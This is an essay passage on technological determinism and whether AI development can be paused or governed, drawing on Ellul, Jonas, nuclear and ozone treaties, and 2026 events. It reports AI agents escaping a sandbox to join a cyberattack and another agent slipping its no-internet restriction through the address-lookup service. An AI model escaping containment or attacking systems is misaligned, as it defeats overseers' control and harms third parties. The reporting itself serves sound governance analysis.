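They respond to cases where people seem to have turned down a technology. Nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal and gas do the same job. Human cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage, so one generation of abstaining proves little. They argue that attempts to forgo a technology fail when it offers quick and overwhelming advantages. Their examples include nuclear weapons and the encryption software that the United States tried to restrict in the 1990s.

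AI would be the extreme case, because machines could in principle do any task. Barnett and colleagues think AI that replaces workers will prevail, although some people hope companies will build AI to assist workers instead. Someone with a vacuum cleaner can clean only the room they are in, but a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. They conclude that full automation will come no matter who builds it, and that the only real choice is whether to hasten it or leave it to others.

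They go on to argue that full automation would be good, and end by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs at Mechanize. A company with this mission has an obvious use for the argument that the work will get done with or without any particular engineer. That commercial interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but it does mean the evidence needs careful checking.

### Efficiency depends on what people count

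The first step treats efficiency as something people can simply measure. But efficiency is a ratio of output to input, and someone has to decide what to count as each.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) retells a case that Winner made famous. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that harvested tomatoes quickly with very little labour. It cost so much that it mainly suited large farms, and the industry lost an estimated 32,000 jobs. An organisation representing farm workers sued the university for spending public money on it. The machine was efficient if the measure was a large grower's cost per tonne, but a public university could have chosen a different measure.

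In the 1980s, the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker built a general theory, the *social construction of technology*, on this kind of observation. In their best-known case, athletic young men saw the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s as fast and daring, while many other people saw it as dangerous. "The best bicycle" had no single meaning until those groups settled what a bicycle was for. Inventors offered the air-filled tyre as a way to reduce vibration, but racing cyclists did not want that and accepted the tyre only when it turned out to be faster. On this theory, the path of a technology depends on which group's interpretation prevails.

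The theory has its own weakness. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel points out in *Three philosophical perspectives on the relation between technology and society* that it gives no independent place to what is technically feasible. Cyclists could argue about wheels, but they still needed someone who could make a strong, light one.

Roden uses Ellul's own theory to challenge its idea of efficiency. *In and Out of Control* argues that Ellul's account of what technique essentially is, the pursuit of efficiency, is incompatible with his account of the conditions under which technique becomes autonomous. Techniques can multiply as Ellul describes only if people can copy them from one setting to another. Roden draws on the philosopher Jacques Derrida's idea of iterability, that people can repeat a sign in new contexts where it may mean something else. Techniques that people can copy this freely likewise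 have no single purpose built into them. When operational research moved from armies to businesses, for example, what counted as a good result changed.

Roden therefore drops the claim that technology has an essence and keeps the rest of the argument. He allows that technical development may still reinforce itself and escape control, but this doesn't tell us which values will prevail. His version undermines Ellul's picture of a society ruled completely by efficiency. It also weakens the fourth step, because people who adapt to the same techniques may come to want different things. It doesn't refute strong futility, because people may be unable to steer a process even if it could end in many different ways.

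### Competition as the mechanism

The political scientist Allan Dafoe offers a better defence of the second step than Ellul did. He explains technological determinism through military and economic competition. States and firms that adopt a powerful technology defeat or outsell those that refuse it, so eventually only the adopters are left. This can happen even if nobody wants the technology or admires efficiency.

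This also explains how Ellul and the sociologists can both be right. Dafoe thinks how much people can choose technology's course depends largely on the scale considered. Designers and customers in one industry have plenty of room to choose over a few years, but a century of rivalry between great powers may remove most of the choices that made anyone weaker.

If competition is what makes technology hard to steer, then rules that bind all the competitors should make it easier. Suppose two AI companies can each wait for better safeguards or race ahead without them. The numbers show how good each outcome is for one company, and its rival faces the same choice:

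| | Rival waits | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 3 | 1 |
| Company races | 4 | 2 |

Racing earns a company one point more than waiting, whatever its rival does. Both companies therefore race and get 2 points each, although both would have got 3 if they had waited. Each can truthfully say that it would have done worse by waiting alone. If a regulator fines any company that races 2 points, however, racing is worth 2 if the rival waits and nothing if the rival races, so waiting is better in both cases. In the argument for autonomy, the premise that nobody can change the course alone does not establish the conclusion that nobody can change it.

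A government can impose such a fine on two companies in its own country, but there is no world government to impose one on the United States and China. Van de Poel says AI may be especially hard to control partly because it promises advantages in war as well as in trade, and because some governments care much less than others about developing it responsibly. The competitive argument is therefore far stronger for states than for companies. States can still change each other's incentives through treaties, inspections and sanctions, and the history of dangerous technologies offers some evidence of how often that works.

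### What simultaneous invention shows

Simultaneous invention, which Ellul also cited, is the best evidence for the third step, and Barnett and colleagues are right that it is common. But although Hall and Héroult worked independently of each other, they had the same chemistry to build on, the same new supply of electricity from dynamos, and the same prospect of a market for cheap aluminium. Their case shows that simultaneous invention tends to happen when many people have the means to make something and a reason to want it.

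Those conditions can differ, and governments can affect some of them. Hall worked in a woodshed at his family's home, where no official could have known what he was doing. AI companies depend on advanced chips that few firms can make. Governments can restrict access to those chips, an option they had no equivalent of in 1886, though better software may make such restrictions less effective over time.

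The list of inventions that two people made at once is also a biased sample, because historians cannot count the things that were possible but that nobody invented.

Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, offers some cases of technologies that people could have used and did not. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but not on carts. The usual explanation is that they had no suitable draught animals, which Drago rejects because they could have used wheelbarrows. The ancient Greeks built a geared astronomical computer in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. (Drago has a commercial interest too. He co-founded Workshop Labs, which is building AI systems aligned to individual users.)

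Barnett and colleagues could answer that wheeled transport eventually reached Mexico. Drago objects that no history could then count against their view, because they can say of any neglected technology that it offered no decisive advantage or that it will arrive later. The objection is partly fair. The claim that nobody can forgo a technology with overwhelming advantages is testable only if its supporters name the technologies beforehand. Barnett and colleagues do name AI, but their explanation of human cloning looks more like an excuse made afterwards.

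Drago's best example of steering is renewable energy. Governments subsidised it for years until increased production made it cheap enough to compete with fossil fuels. His example of the Moon landings is weaker. It shows that a government can bring a technology forward by decades, but the American government did so because it was competing with the Soviet Union.

Critics on LessWrong raised different objections. One pointed out that printers in China had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but a script with thousands of characters made it far less useful there than in Europe. So the same invention can have very different consequences in different places. The critic also recalled Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of five incoming American missiles to be a false alarm. Even if nuclear missiles were bound to exist, what happened after the warning depended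 partly on him.

As an example of a fixed sequence, Ellul argued that atomic research had to produce the bomb before it could produce industrial energy, and Heystee repeats the point as a lesson for AI. The history of physics doesn't support this claim, because Enrico Fermi's team ran the first nuclear reactor in Chicago in December 1942, more than two and a half years before the first bomb test, and the plutonium in that bomb came from later reactors. Power stations came after the bomb largely because a government at war was paying for a weapon.

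### Momentum and co-evolution

Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power, took a position between Ellul and the sociologists. He held that people can shape a technological system fairly easily while it is young. As it grows, it acquires laws that help sustain it, and investors, trained staff, suppliers and customers who have reasons to keep it going. Hughes called the result *technological momentum*. People with interests in an old, large system resist changes to it, which can make the system look autonomous to anyone who tries to change it. This resistance varies from one system to another.

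Political decisions can also give a technology its momentum. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) gives the example of the Gauge Act of 1846, in which the British Parliament settled a dispute between railway companies over track width. Engineers built on that decision for generations.

Van de Poel sorts all these positions into three views. On the first, technology develops by its own laws and determines what happens to society. He finds this view among people who fear that AI will end humanity and among governments and firms that present AI as unstoppable progress. On the second, people make technology and can design their values into it. The European Union's expert group on AI took this approach in 2019, when it listed principles such as fairness and the prevention of harm. Van de Poel prefers a third view, on which technology and society shape each other and neither fully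 determines the other. On this view, some parts of a technology are very hard to change, and new technologies will always bring surprises.

Van de Poel admits that it is hard to show that the third view describes the world better. The claim that neither fully determines the other also fits almost any mixture of the two. The third view's advantage is practical, because it helps people see which parts of AI development are hard to change and why. He recommends introducing AI gradually, with small guided trials like those for new medicines. Such trials would be pointless on the first view and could seem unnecessary on the second.

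### The date, the order and the owners

Even if Barnett and colleagues are right that fully automated economies are bound to come, strong futility does not follow, because several important things about their arrival would remain open.

One thing people can influence is when a technology arrives. Barnett and colleagues grant that people may be able to delay or regulate the use of a technology they cannot forgo. Their case for working at Mechanize also assumes that people can make automation come sooner. If more engineers can speed it up, having fewer engineers or chips would presumably slow it down. Barnett and colleagues expect automation to produce cures that could greatly extend billions of lives, so they cannot also hold that delay makes no difference.

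The order in which technologies arrive matters too. Drago writes, "You do not require bigger arrows to build bigger shields." He and others use the term *differential technological development* for deliberately speeding up protective technologies. Suppose a dangerous kind of AI is four years away and the safeguards against it are five years away. Delaying the AI by two years would let the safeguards arrive first, but only if the delay did not also hold up the safeguards. That condition is hard to meet because researchers often need a capable AI system to learn how to make one safe.

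Ownership may matter most. Drago quotes an earlier article in which Barnett estimated a one in three chance that human wages would fall below subsistence level within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. Barnett and his colleagues expect people to live well anyway, on investments, government payments and charity. Whether most people prosper or starve would then depend on property and tax law, which legislatures write. Another contributor to the LessWrong debate accepted that automation is inevitable but also concluded that societies can still decide who controls it and who benefits.

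A pessimist can extend the argument to cover each of these by adding that competition may also fix the date, and that whoever owns the machines may write the tax laws. Those are separate claims that need their own evidence, and simultaneous invention provides none. Hall and Héroult made the same discovery in the same year, but no one could have predicted from that who would own the aluminium industry.

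### Whether belief in futility brings it about

Lawmakers have often heard that AI is inevitable. Leach studied six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She read about 15 hours of testimony and grouped the statements into themes, one of which was that nobody can stop AI. William Dally, the chief scientist of the chip company NVIDIA, told senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a proposed pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen."

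Leach argues that such beliefs lead senators to dismiss any law that would slow AI or limit the power of AI companies. She also notices that the industry's testimony was inconsistent, since its witnesses described AI both as unstoppable and as so fragile that anything beyond light regulation might stall it.

The inconsistency is real, but the evidence for an effect on legislation is weak. A study of what people said at hearings cannot show what they would have done if they had believed something else. Blumenthal is also an awkward example, because in September 2023 he and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed that an independent body license developers of advanced AI. He evidently considered strict regulation realistic, even though he thought a pause was not.

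Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, find talk of inevitability in three camps that otherwise disagree. They compared one text from each: a warning about extinction from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the investor Marc Andreessen's manifesto for faster progress, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which focuses on present harms. They conclude that each text presents the future as largely settled unless people adopt the remedy that text proposes, and that this narrows the range of policies governments consider. They acknowledge that they have not shown how the ideas reach policymakers.

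They also use the word "deterministic" too broadly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute predicts disaster unless governments act together to halt or strictly control the most advanced AI. The institute therefore assumes that governance can change the outcome, which is close to the opposite of strong futility.

A belief that technology is inevitable could be self-fulfilling. Jedlička describes the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a sound bank that fails because its customers come to believe it will and all withdraw their money. Van de Poel sees something similar in AI, where governments spend heavily because they fear their competitors will, which gives those competitors the same reason to spend.

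Whether this happens depends on what the competitors want. In the table above, each company does best by racing whatever it believes about its rival, so pessimism about the rival doesn't change its choice. Swapping the 3 and the 4 makes each company prefer waiting together to racing alone. If a company thinks its rival will wait with probability p, waiting is then worth 1 + 3p on average and racing is worth 2 + p, so waiting is better when p is above one half. Two companies with identical preferences will both wait if they trust each other and both race if they don't, and a widely read essay on why everyone will race could lead them to race when they would otherwise have waited. Jakub Pachocki's call for AI companies to slow down together suggests that some people in the industry see their situation this way.

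Predictions of inevitability can also provoke resistance, since people who hear that a machine will certainly replace them may organise against it. Jedlička criticises forecasts in which society watches passively as AI takes over, and points to the 2023 strike in which American screenwriters demanded rules on the use of AI. Nobody has measured which reaction is stronger.

Either reaction would count against strong futility. If believing that governance is futile can make governance fail, then what people believe and do affects the outcome. The belief could still make weak futility true, just as frightened depositors can ruin a solvent bank.

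## Whether dangerous technologies can be stopped or slowed

If people have ever given up a powerful technology that they could have had, technology does not always take its own course. Past cases of restraint therefore test strong futility. Some of the most pessimistic philosophers of technology also recommended restraint.

### The philosophical case for restraint

The philosopher Hans Jonas made the best-known argument for restraint in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He thought technology had changed ethics by giving people the power to harm all of humanity, including people not yet born. He wanted decision-makers to give more weight to the worse forecast when the stakes are that high and forecasts conflict.

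Jonas argued that technology moves in large, fast steps that leave little time to correct mistakes, whereas evolution moves in small steps and can survive many errors. He also thought people are freest before they start developing a technology, because each step commits them to the next. But his main argument is moral. People may risk what belongs to them, but nobody owns the existence of humanity, and future people cannot consent to the risk.

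Suppose a project has a 95% chance of making everyone much richer and a 5% chance of ending human life. Someone who weighs benefits by their probability might approve it if the riches were great enough, but Jonas would reject it no matter how great they were. He thought leaders may risk everything only to avert a supreme evil, not to improve a life that is already tolerable.

The exception matters a great deal for AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives two reasons for building it. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he fears that if his side doesn't build it, authoritarian powers will. Jonas's rule would probably exclude the first reason because it is about improving life. The second is about averting an evil, so someone who fully accepts Jonas's rule could still build AI if they feared a rival's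 AI enough.

Jonas's rule has a serious weakness, because people can tell a frightening story about almost any technology, and often about doing without it too. Cass Sunstein has made this objection to precautionary rules in general, and Roden adds that some futures may be too alien for anyone to say which forecast is worse. The rule works best when only one side of the choice could end in catastrophe.

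Ellul recommended restraint too, although his readers often take him for a fatalist. In the foreword to the American edition of *The Technological Society*, he denied that the future he described was inevitable. The philosopher Nolen Gertz, writing in Commonweal in 2023, lists the three ways out that Ellul saw: a nuclear war, an intervention by God, or enough people recognising their situation and choosing to live differently. Gertz argues that Ellul wrote his books hoping for the third. On this reading, Ellul rejected strong futility, though he didn't think success was likely.

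Ellul proposed an ethics of non-power, which means deciding not to do something one is able to do. A company practises non-power if it has the chips to train a larger model and chooses not to use them. This is coherent as personal advice, but as a policy it faces a difficulty Ellul himself described, which is that those who decline an efficient method tend to lose influence to those who adopt it.

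The Greek-French philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis saw restraint as a task for a whole society. Nikoletos (2024), in *Cornelius Castoriadis and Jacques Ellul on the dilemmas of technical autonomy*, finds that both men feared a society that pursues ever more technical mastery without asking why. Ellul responded with spiritual and ethical refusal, while Castoriadis turned to democracy. He thought a self-governing people has no outside authority to tell it where to stop, so it has to limit itself. His model was ancient Athens, where a citizen could be prosecuted for proposing an unlawful decree even after the assembly had voted for it.

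A society that limits itself by law prevents its own members from undercutting each other, but it cannot bind other societies. Most of the history of restraint is about how people have dealt with that problem.

### Three technologies that people held back

| | Recombinant DNA | Nuclear weapons | Ozone-depleting chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who refrained | Molecular biologists in many countries | Most of the states that considered building them | Almost every government, and the firms they regulate |
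| Mechanism | A public letter, then safety rules | A treaty, inspections, alliances and sanctions | A treaty, trade restrictions and a fund for poorer countries |
| How long | About seven months, from July 1974 to February 1975 | Since 1970, with several exceptions | Since 1989, with limits that tightened over time |
| Cost | Some delayed experiments | An unequal bargain, and decades of enforcement | About $21 billion for the United States, by its government's estimate |

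Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put genes from a monkey virus, which caused tumours in rodents, into a type of bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist objected, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment until they understood the risks better. As far as anyone knows, everyone complied. The following February, scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for riskier experiments.

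The biologists acted before anyone had been hurt, so this is a real case of anticipatory governance. It was also an easy one, because few laboratories could do the experiments, most relied on public money, and nobody yet had a product to sell. In a 2008 essay in Nature, Berg drew a lesson that is discouraging for advanced AI, where companies already dominate research. He wrote that scientists in public institutions should agree on rules early, because it would be too late once companies dominated the research.

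Nuclear weapons are a harder test because they offer an enormous military advantage. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five states might have them by the 1970s, but nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, forbids all but five of its members to acquire the weapons. The other members accept inspections of their nuclear material and in return get help with civil nuclear energy and a promise that the five will work towards disarmament. Inspection is feasible because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are difficult to make and which inspectors can count.

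Barnett and colleagues use nuclear weapons as an example of a technology too useful to forgo. But the political scientist Philipp Bleek counts 31 countries that have at least explored building them, of which 17 started programmes and only ten obtained weapons. One of the ten, South Africa, later dismantled its six bombs. Barnett and colleagues could reply that many of the countries that never obtained weapons, such as West Germany and South Korea, had American protection and so had the benefits of a bomb without building one. That is a good reply, but it implies that alliances can change what a state does.

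The treaty did much less to restrain the states that already had nuclear weapons. The world's stockpile grew from roughly 40,000 warheads in 1970 to more than 60,000 in the mid-1980s, nearly all of them American or Soviet. It fell steeply only after relations between the two countries improved. This part of the treaty's record is less encouraging for AI, because the countries and companies that people most want to slow down are the leaders.

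The clearest success is the phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, before scientists had established that CFCs caused the ozone hole over Antarctica. The protocol at first required rich countries only to halve their use, but later amendments required a full phase-out by 1996. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed outside, which gave those countries a reason to join, and every country eventually did. CFC emissions rose unexpectedly in the 2010s, but scientists traced much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions then fell again.

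The Montreal Protocol is a counterexample to the claim that governing technology in advance is always futile. Governments foresaw a harm, acted on the forecast, and significantly changed the outcome. Still, the incentives were unusually favourable. Sunstein reports in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that the American government expected the benefits to exceed the costs many times over, even if no other country acted. AI companies, by contrast, describe a race in which any company that waits alone loses out. Chemical firms also had substitutes to sell. A safer kind of AI could be a similar substitute if it performed as well as the dangerous kind, but nobody can guarantee that it would.

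### How collections of cases mislead

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, lists other examples in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), including human cloning, geoengineering and the genetic modification of people, which many countries have avoided without any explicit agreement. She also mentions that from the 1970s to the 2000s American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about half a million people a year. That ban is good evidence that people can hold back a valuable technology, but it also shows that doing so can be a mistake.

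In *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas gathers historical cases of technological restraint and argues that it is more common than people suppose. Because abandoned technologies leave few traces, anyone who judges by the technologies in use will underestimate how often people have rejected one.

A list of technologies that people have refused to pursue can overstate how often restraint works. Some of the technologies may have been useless or too expensive, so declining them took no restraint. Others may still be developed. And some refusals are false. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Someone compiling a list in 1980 could easily have counted the Soviet refusal as a success.

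Researchers can avoid selection bias by choosing the group of cases before looking at how they turned out, as Bleek did by starting with every country that explored building a nuclear bomb. Nobody has a comparable list of every technology that was dangerous, feasible and tempting. Without one, the existing collections of cases can show that restraint is possible and under what conditions it has worked, but they can't be used to estimate the odds that AI will be restrained.

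### The stops of 2026

Until 2026, people debating whether AI could be stopped had few actual cases to discuss. The first major one came on 12 June, when the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, so the company disabled both models for every customer. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after what *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) describes as a review of national security concerns. Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

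Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that officials had also asked the company to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and let them approve access customer by customer. So a government can take a leading model off the market with laws it already has. But these measures restricted who could use finished models and did not stop Anthropic or OpenAI from training new ones.

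OpenAI's first pause did affect training. In July, thousands of its AI agents broke out of a *sandbox*, a test environment meant to be sealed off, and hundreds of them took part in a cyberattack on another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, as it announced on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

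OpenAI had a second reason to stop. On 7 August it concluded that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy. In that policy, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. The promise was voluntary, as Fortune (2026) pointed out. OpenAI reported that the pause brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring would use about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

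By 11 September OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access found a way to send questions to a public chatbot through the service that looks up web addresses. Kahn (2026) concludes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the August improvements had been insufficient. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company now runs frontier training without live internet access and has a central system that can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

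The first remedy failed within five weeks of its announcement, which counts against short pauses. The second produced a lasting change in how OpenAI trains its models. If the danger AI systems pose during development is one of the outcomes that matter, this change is modest evidence against strong futility. The evidence would be stronger if an outsider had checked that the new controls work.

Anthropic later put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei disclosed the delay in an essay on 30 November, saying it was mainly to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei said no security incident had prompted it. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models.

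Both companies stopped in order to continue more safely, so none of this is restraint in Ellul's sense. OpenAI came closer to such restraint hours after Amodei's essay, when its *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, argue that people could be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. That is a reason not to build something one could build, even if it worked as intended. But they would relax the limits as confidence in safety grew, and they did not explain how anyone would enforce them, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026).

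### The statement on pacing

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading Western AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which Clark reprints in full in *Import AI 467*. The signatories write that their companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. They think society may need "the option to buy time". But they say that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They ask the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

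The open letter drew 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who also signed, later put the number at about 1,337. Other signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety work at Google DeepMind. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi, 2026) reports Andrew Trask's calculation that about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed by the evening of the first day, compared with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. It also notes that Elon Musk's xAI was conspicuously missing.

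The signatories do not ask anyone to slow down now, so their request is narrower than the headlines suggested. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network says that many of them want only the ability to pause, not a pause itself. The comments they posted beside their names show that they also disagree with each other, according to The Decoder.

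The statement gives little support to strong futility, because asking for tools to slow AI down would make no sense if no tool could do it. It supports a weaker and more worrying claim, that nobody would know how to slow AI development if it became necessary tomorrow.

Their employers have an interest in this wording, since a company that cannot slow down alone has an excuse to carry on. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape it, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the political scientist Dave Karpf makes a related complaint about Amodei's September essay. He agrees that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, but points out that Amodei ran the company that was winning when he proposed slowing down.

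### Whether rivals would stop too

The stops of 2026 show that people can quickly halt the training and use of the most advanced AI, and that companies survive it. AI development is therefore not beyond human control, as an eclipse is. The stops are much weaker evidence about whether everyone would stop at once, or for how long.

When OpenAI paused in the summer, its closest rival, Anthropic, did not. Anthropic pointed to a 186-page report on its own risks and said it had no need to slow down while its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Only a few weeks later, in September, Amodei called for slowing down, and by the end of November he had announced the six-week delay. Anthropic may have been following OpenAI's example or responding to the same worrying results. Amodei hopes for what he calls a race to the top, in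 which companies copy each other's good practices, but one sequence of events is weak evidence for it.

OpenAI's pauses are also a weak test of whether competition makes restraint impossible. A company whose agents are attacking other people's computers has selfish reasons to stop, such as avoiding lawsuits and keeping its customers' trust. Anthropic's delay is a better test because it did not follow an incident. It suggests that a leading company will give up some time for safety, though it is unknown how much more it would give up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might develop the technology first.

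Several people have proposed ways to get AI companies to pause together. The oldest detailed scheme is *Coordinated Pausing*, which Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett published in 2023. When one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, every developer pauses certain kinds of research until they have dealt with the danger. Public pressure, a contract, a shared auditor or a law could hold developers to the pause. But competition law may treat an agreement among rivals to hold back products as a cartel. In September 2026 a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) urged AI companies to negotiate a pacing framework that outsiders could verify. The same month, Altman raised with OpenAI's staff the idea of a joint voluntary pause, though Siddiqui (2026) warned in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that rivals might be hard to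 persuade.

The nuclear and ozone treaties had ways to verify compliance, which AI lacks. Inspectors can weigh uranium, and instruments on mountaintops can detect CFCs in the air. If an AI company promises to stop training, its rivals have no reliable way to check. Anthropic has begun to admit embedded evaluators with access like that of employees, which is a start within one company. An agreement with China would need verification that works between states that do not trust each other. So far, the two governments have agreed on a hotline for reporting incidents.

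A company that pauses alone also falls further behind as progress speeds up. If AI software doubles in quality every six months, a rival that keeps working gains about 17% during a six-week delay. If it doubles every 1.7 months, as in the tenth doubling of the fastest case in the growth model above, the rival gains about 75%. A company that can wait six weeks in 2026 and stay competitive may fall ruinously behind if it waits that long a few years later, when a pause would be most useful. That is a reason to build the means of verification early, while companies can still stop without an agreement and remain competitive.

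## The argument that AI's effects cannot be foreseen

The third premise of the case against anticipatory governance is that nobody can foresee the effects of a self-augmenting process such as AI development. Anticipatory governance requires acting on effects that nobody has seen yet. This is harder than responding to past events, as OpenAI did when it paused training in 2026 because of what its agents had done.

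### Popper on tomorrow's knowledge

The best-known argument for this premise comes from the philosopher of science Karl Popper. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he attacked thinkers, Marxists above all, who believed they had found laws that would let them predict the course of history. He reasoned as follows:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
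3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper defended the second step by arguing that people cannot know today what they will discover only tomorrow, because then they would have discovered it today. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre later gave the example of someone in the Stone Age who predicts the invention of the wheel. To explain the prediction, that person has to describe a wheel, and so invents it. Popper also argued that no predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results.

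This argument is convincing, but it concerns the content of discoveries. People can often predict that someone will make a discovery, and say what it would be good for, without being able to make it themselves. An electricity company can plan for very cheap batteries without knowing any chemistry. In 2022, forecasters estimated when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, without needing to know how to build that AI.

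Popper would not have objected to Guston's or the OECD's approach, because he meant to rule out prophecy, which neither claims to offer. He accepted that social scientists can predict what will happen under certain conditions, as economists try to do. His argument becomes more troubling if AI speeds up research, because more of what matters in five years will then depend on knowledge that nobody has yet. That is a reason to anticipate less far ahead, but not to give up anticipatory governance.

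### Processes with no shortcut

The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process *computationally irreducible* if the only general way to find out where it leads is to follow it step by step. One of his examples is a grid of black and white cells that a computer fills in row by row, starting from a single black cell at the top. A fixed rule sets each new cell's colour according to the three nearest cells in the row above. Under the rule he numbered 30, the colours in the middle column look random, and Wolfram suspected that the only way to learn the colour of the millionth cell is to work through the rows above it. The rule involves no chance, so someone can know everything about how a process works and still be unable to predict its outcome without working through the steps.

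Uricchio and Scagliola (2026), writing on anticipatory governance in *Governing the Rule Space*, apply the idea to European policy on quantum technologies. A regulator who relied on prediction would ask which component of a quantum computer will become scarce, and when. They think any answer would be fragile, because the technology, the demand for it and world politics all change together, and firms react to whatever the regulator does.

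They propose that the regulator compare possible rules instead. Europe could become less dependent on a few suppliers by subsidizing pilot production lines, coordinating public purchasing, partnering with trusted foreign suppliers or setting common standards, but each option would have different side effects. For example, governments that adopt a standard too early may lock in an immature design.

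Uricchio and Scagliola distinguish irreducibility from randomness and from complete unpredictability. They treat the claim that legal systems are irreducible only as a working hypothesis, since nobody has demonstrated it. They also cite work by the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, who found that some irreducible processes become predictable when described more coarsely. Similarly, an engineer can calculate the pressure of a gas without following its molecules. Uricchio and Scagliola do not think their method replaces precaution.

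Some features of AI are predictable too. Without training a neural network, nobody can say what the billions of numbers inside it will be, but AI companies have often predicted a large model's pretraining loss fairly well from smaller models. Such trends can break, as the trend in OpenAI's loss did in early 2026. People may also care about things they can't predict from a model's loss, such as whether it will try to escape from a test environment. Irreducibility is a good reason to ask which features of AI development are predictable rather than assume that none are.

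Even if people can learn where a process leads only by running it, they can try to run it somewhere safe first. Companies do this when they test a model before release. But test environments can leak, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, and nobody can run a trial copy of society to see how it responds.

### Agents that leave the human system

Roden (2013), in *The Disconnection Thesis*, gives a more radical reason to think that people cannot foresee where technology leads. He starts from a 1993 essay by the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who predicted that machines more intelligent than people would end human dominance of the planet. Roden defends a weaker claim, that descendants of present-day humans could cease to be human through technical change. He counts AI systems among these possible descendants.

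Roden defines these *posthumans* by their independence from a network he calls the "Wide Human", rather than by the loss of some human essence. The network is made up of people and the things that depend on them, including languages, legal codes, cities, farm animals, mobile phones and toothbrushes. Something belongs to the network if it cannot keep functioning without the network and contributes to it in some way. A posthuman is something that came from the network but can now, because of technical change, function and reproduce outside it. Roden calls this break a *disconnection*.

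The definition concerns independence rather than intelligence, so a machine could be far cleverer than any person and never disconnect. Roden noted that the AI systems of his time did not qualify, because people had to build, maintain and power them. The agents that broke out of OpenAI's test environment did not qualify either, because they still needed computers that people own and repair.

Roden uses this account to argue against precaution:

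1. Nobody can be sure that a technology could cause a disconnection until somebody has built a working version of it.
2. A disconnection would be unprecedented, so it is probably *diachronically emergent*. This means that it would result from a process that unfolds over time, and that nobody could infer it from the state in which the process began.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the morally important traits of posthumans before any exist.
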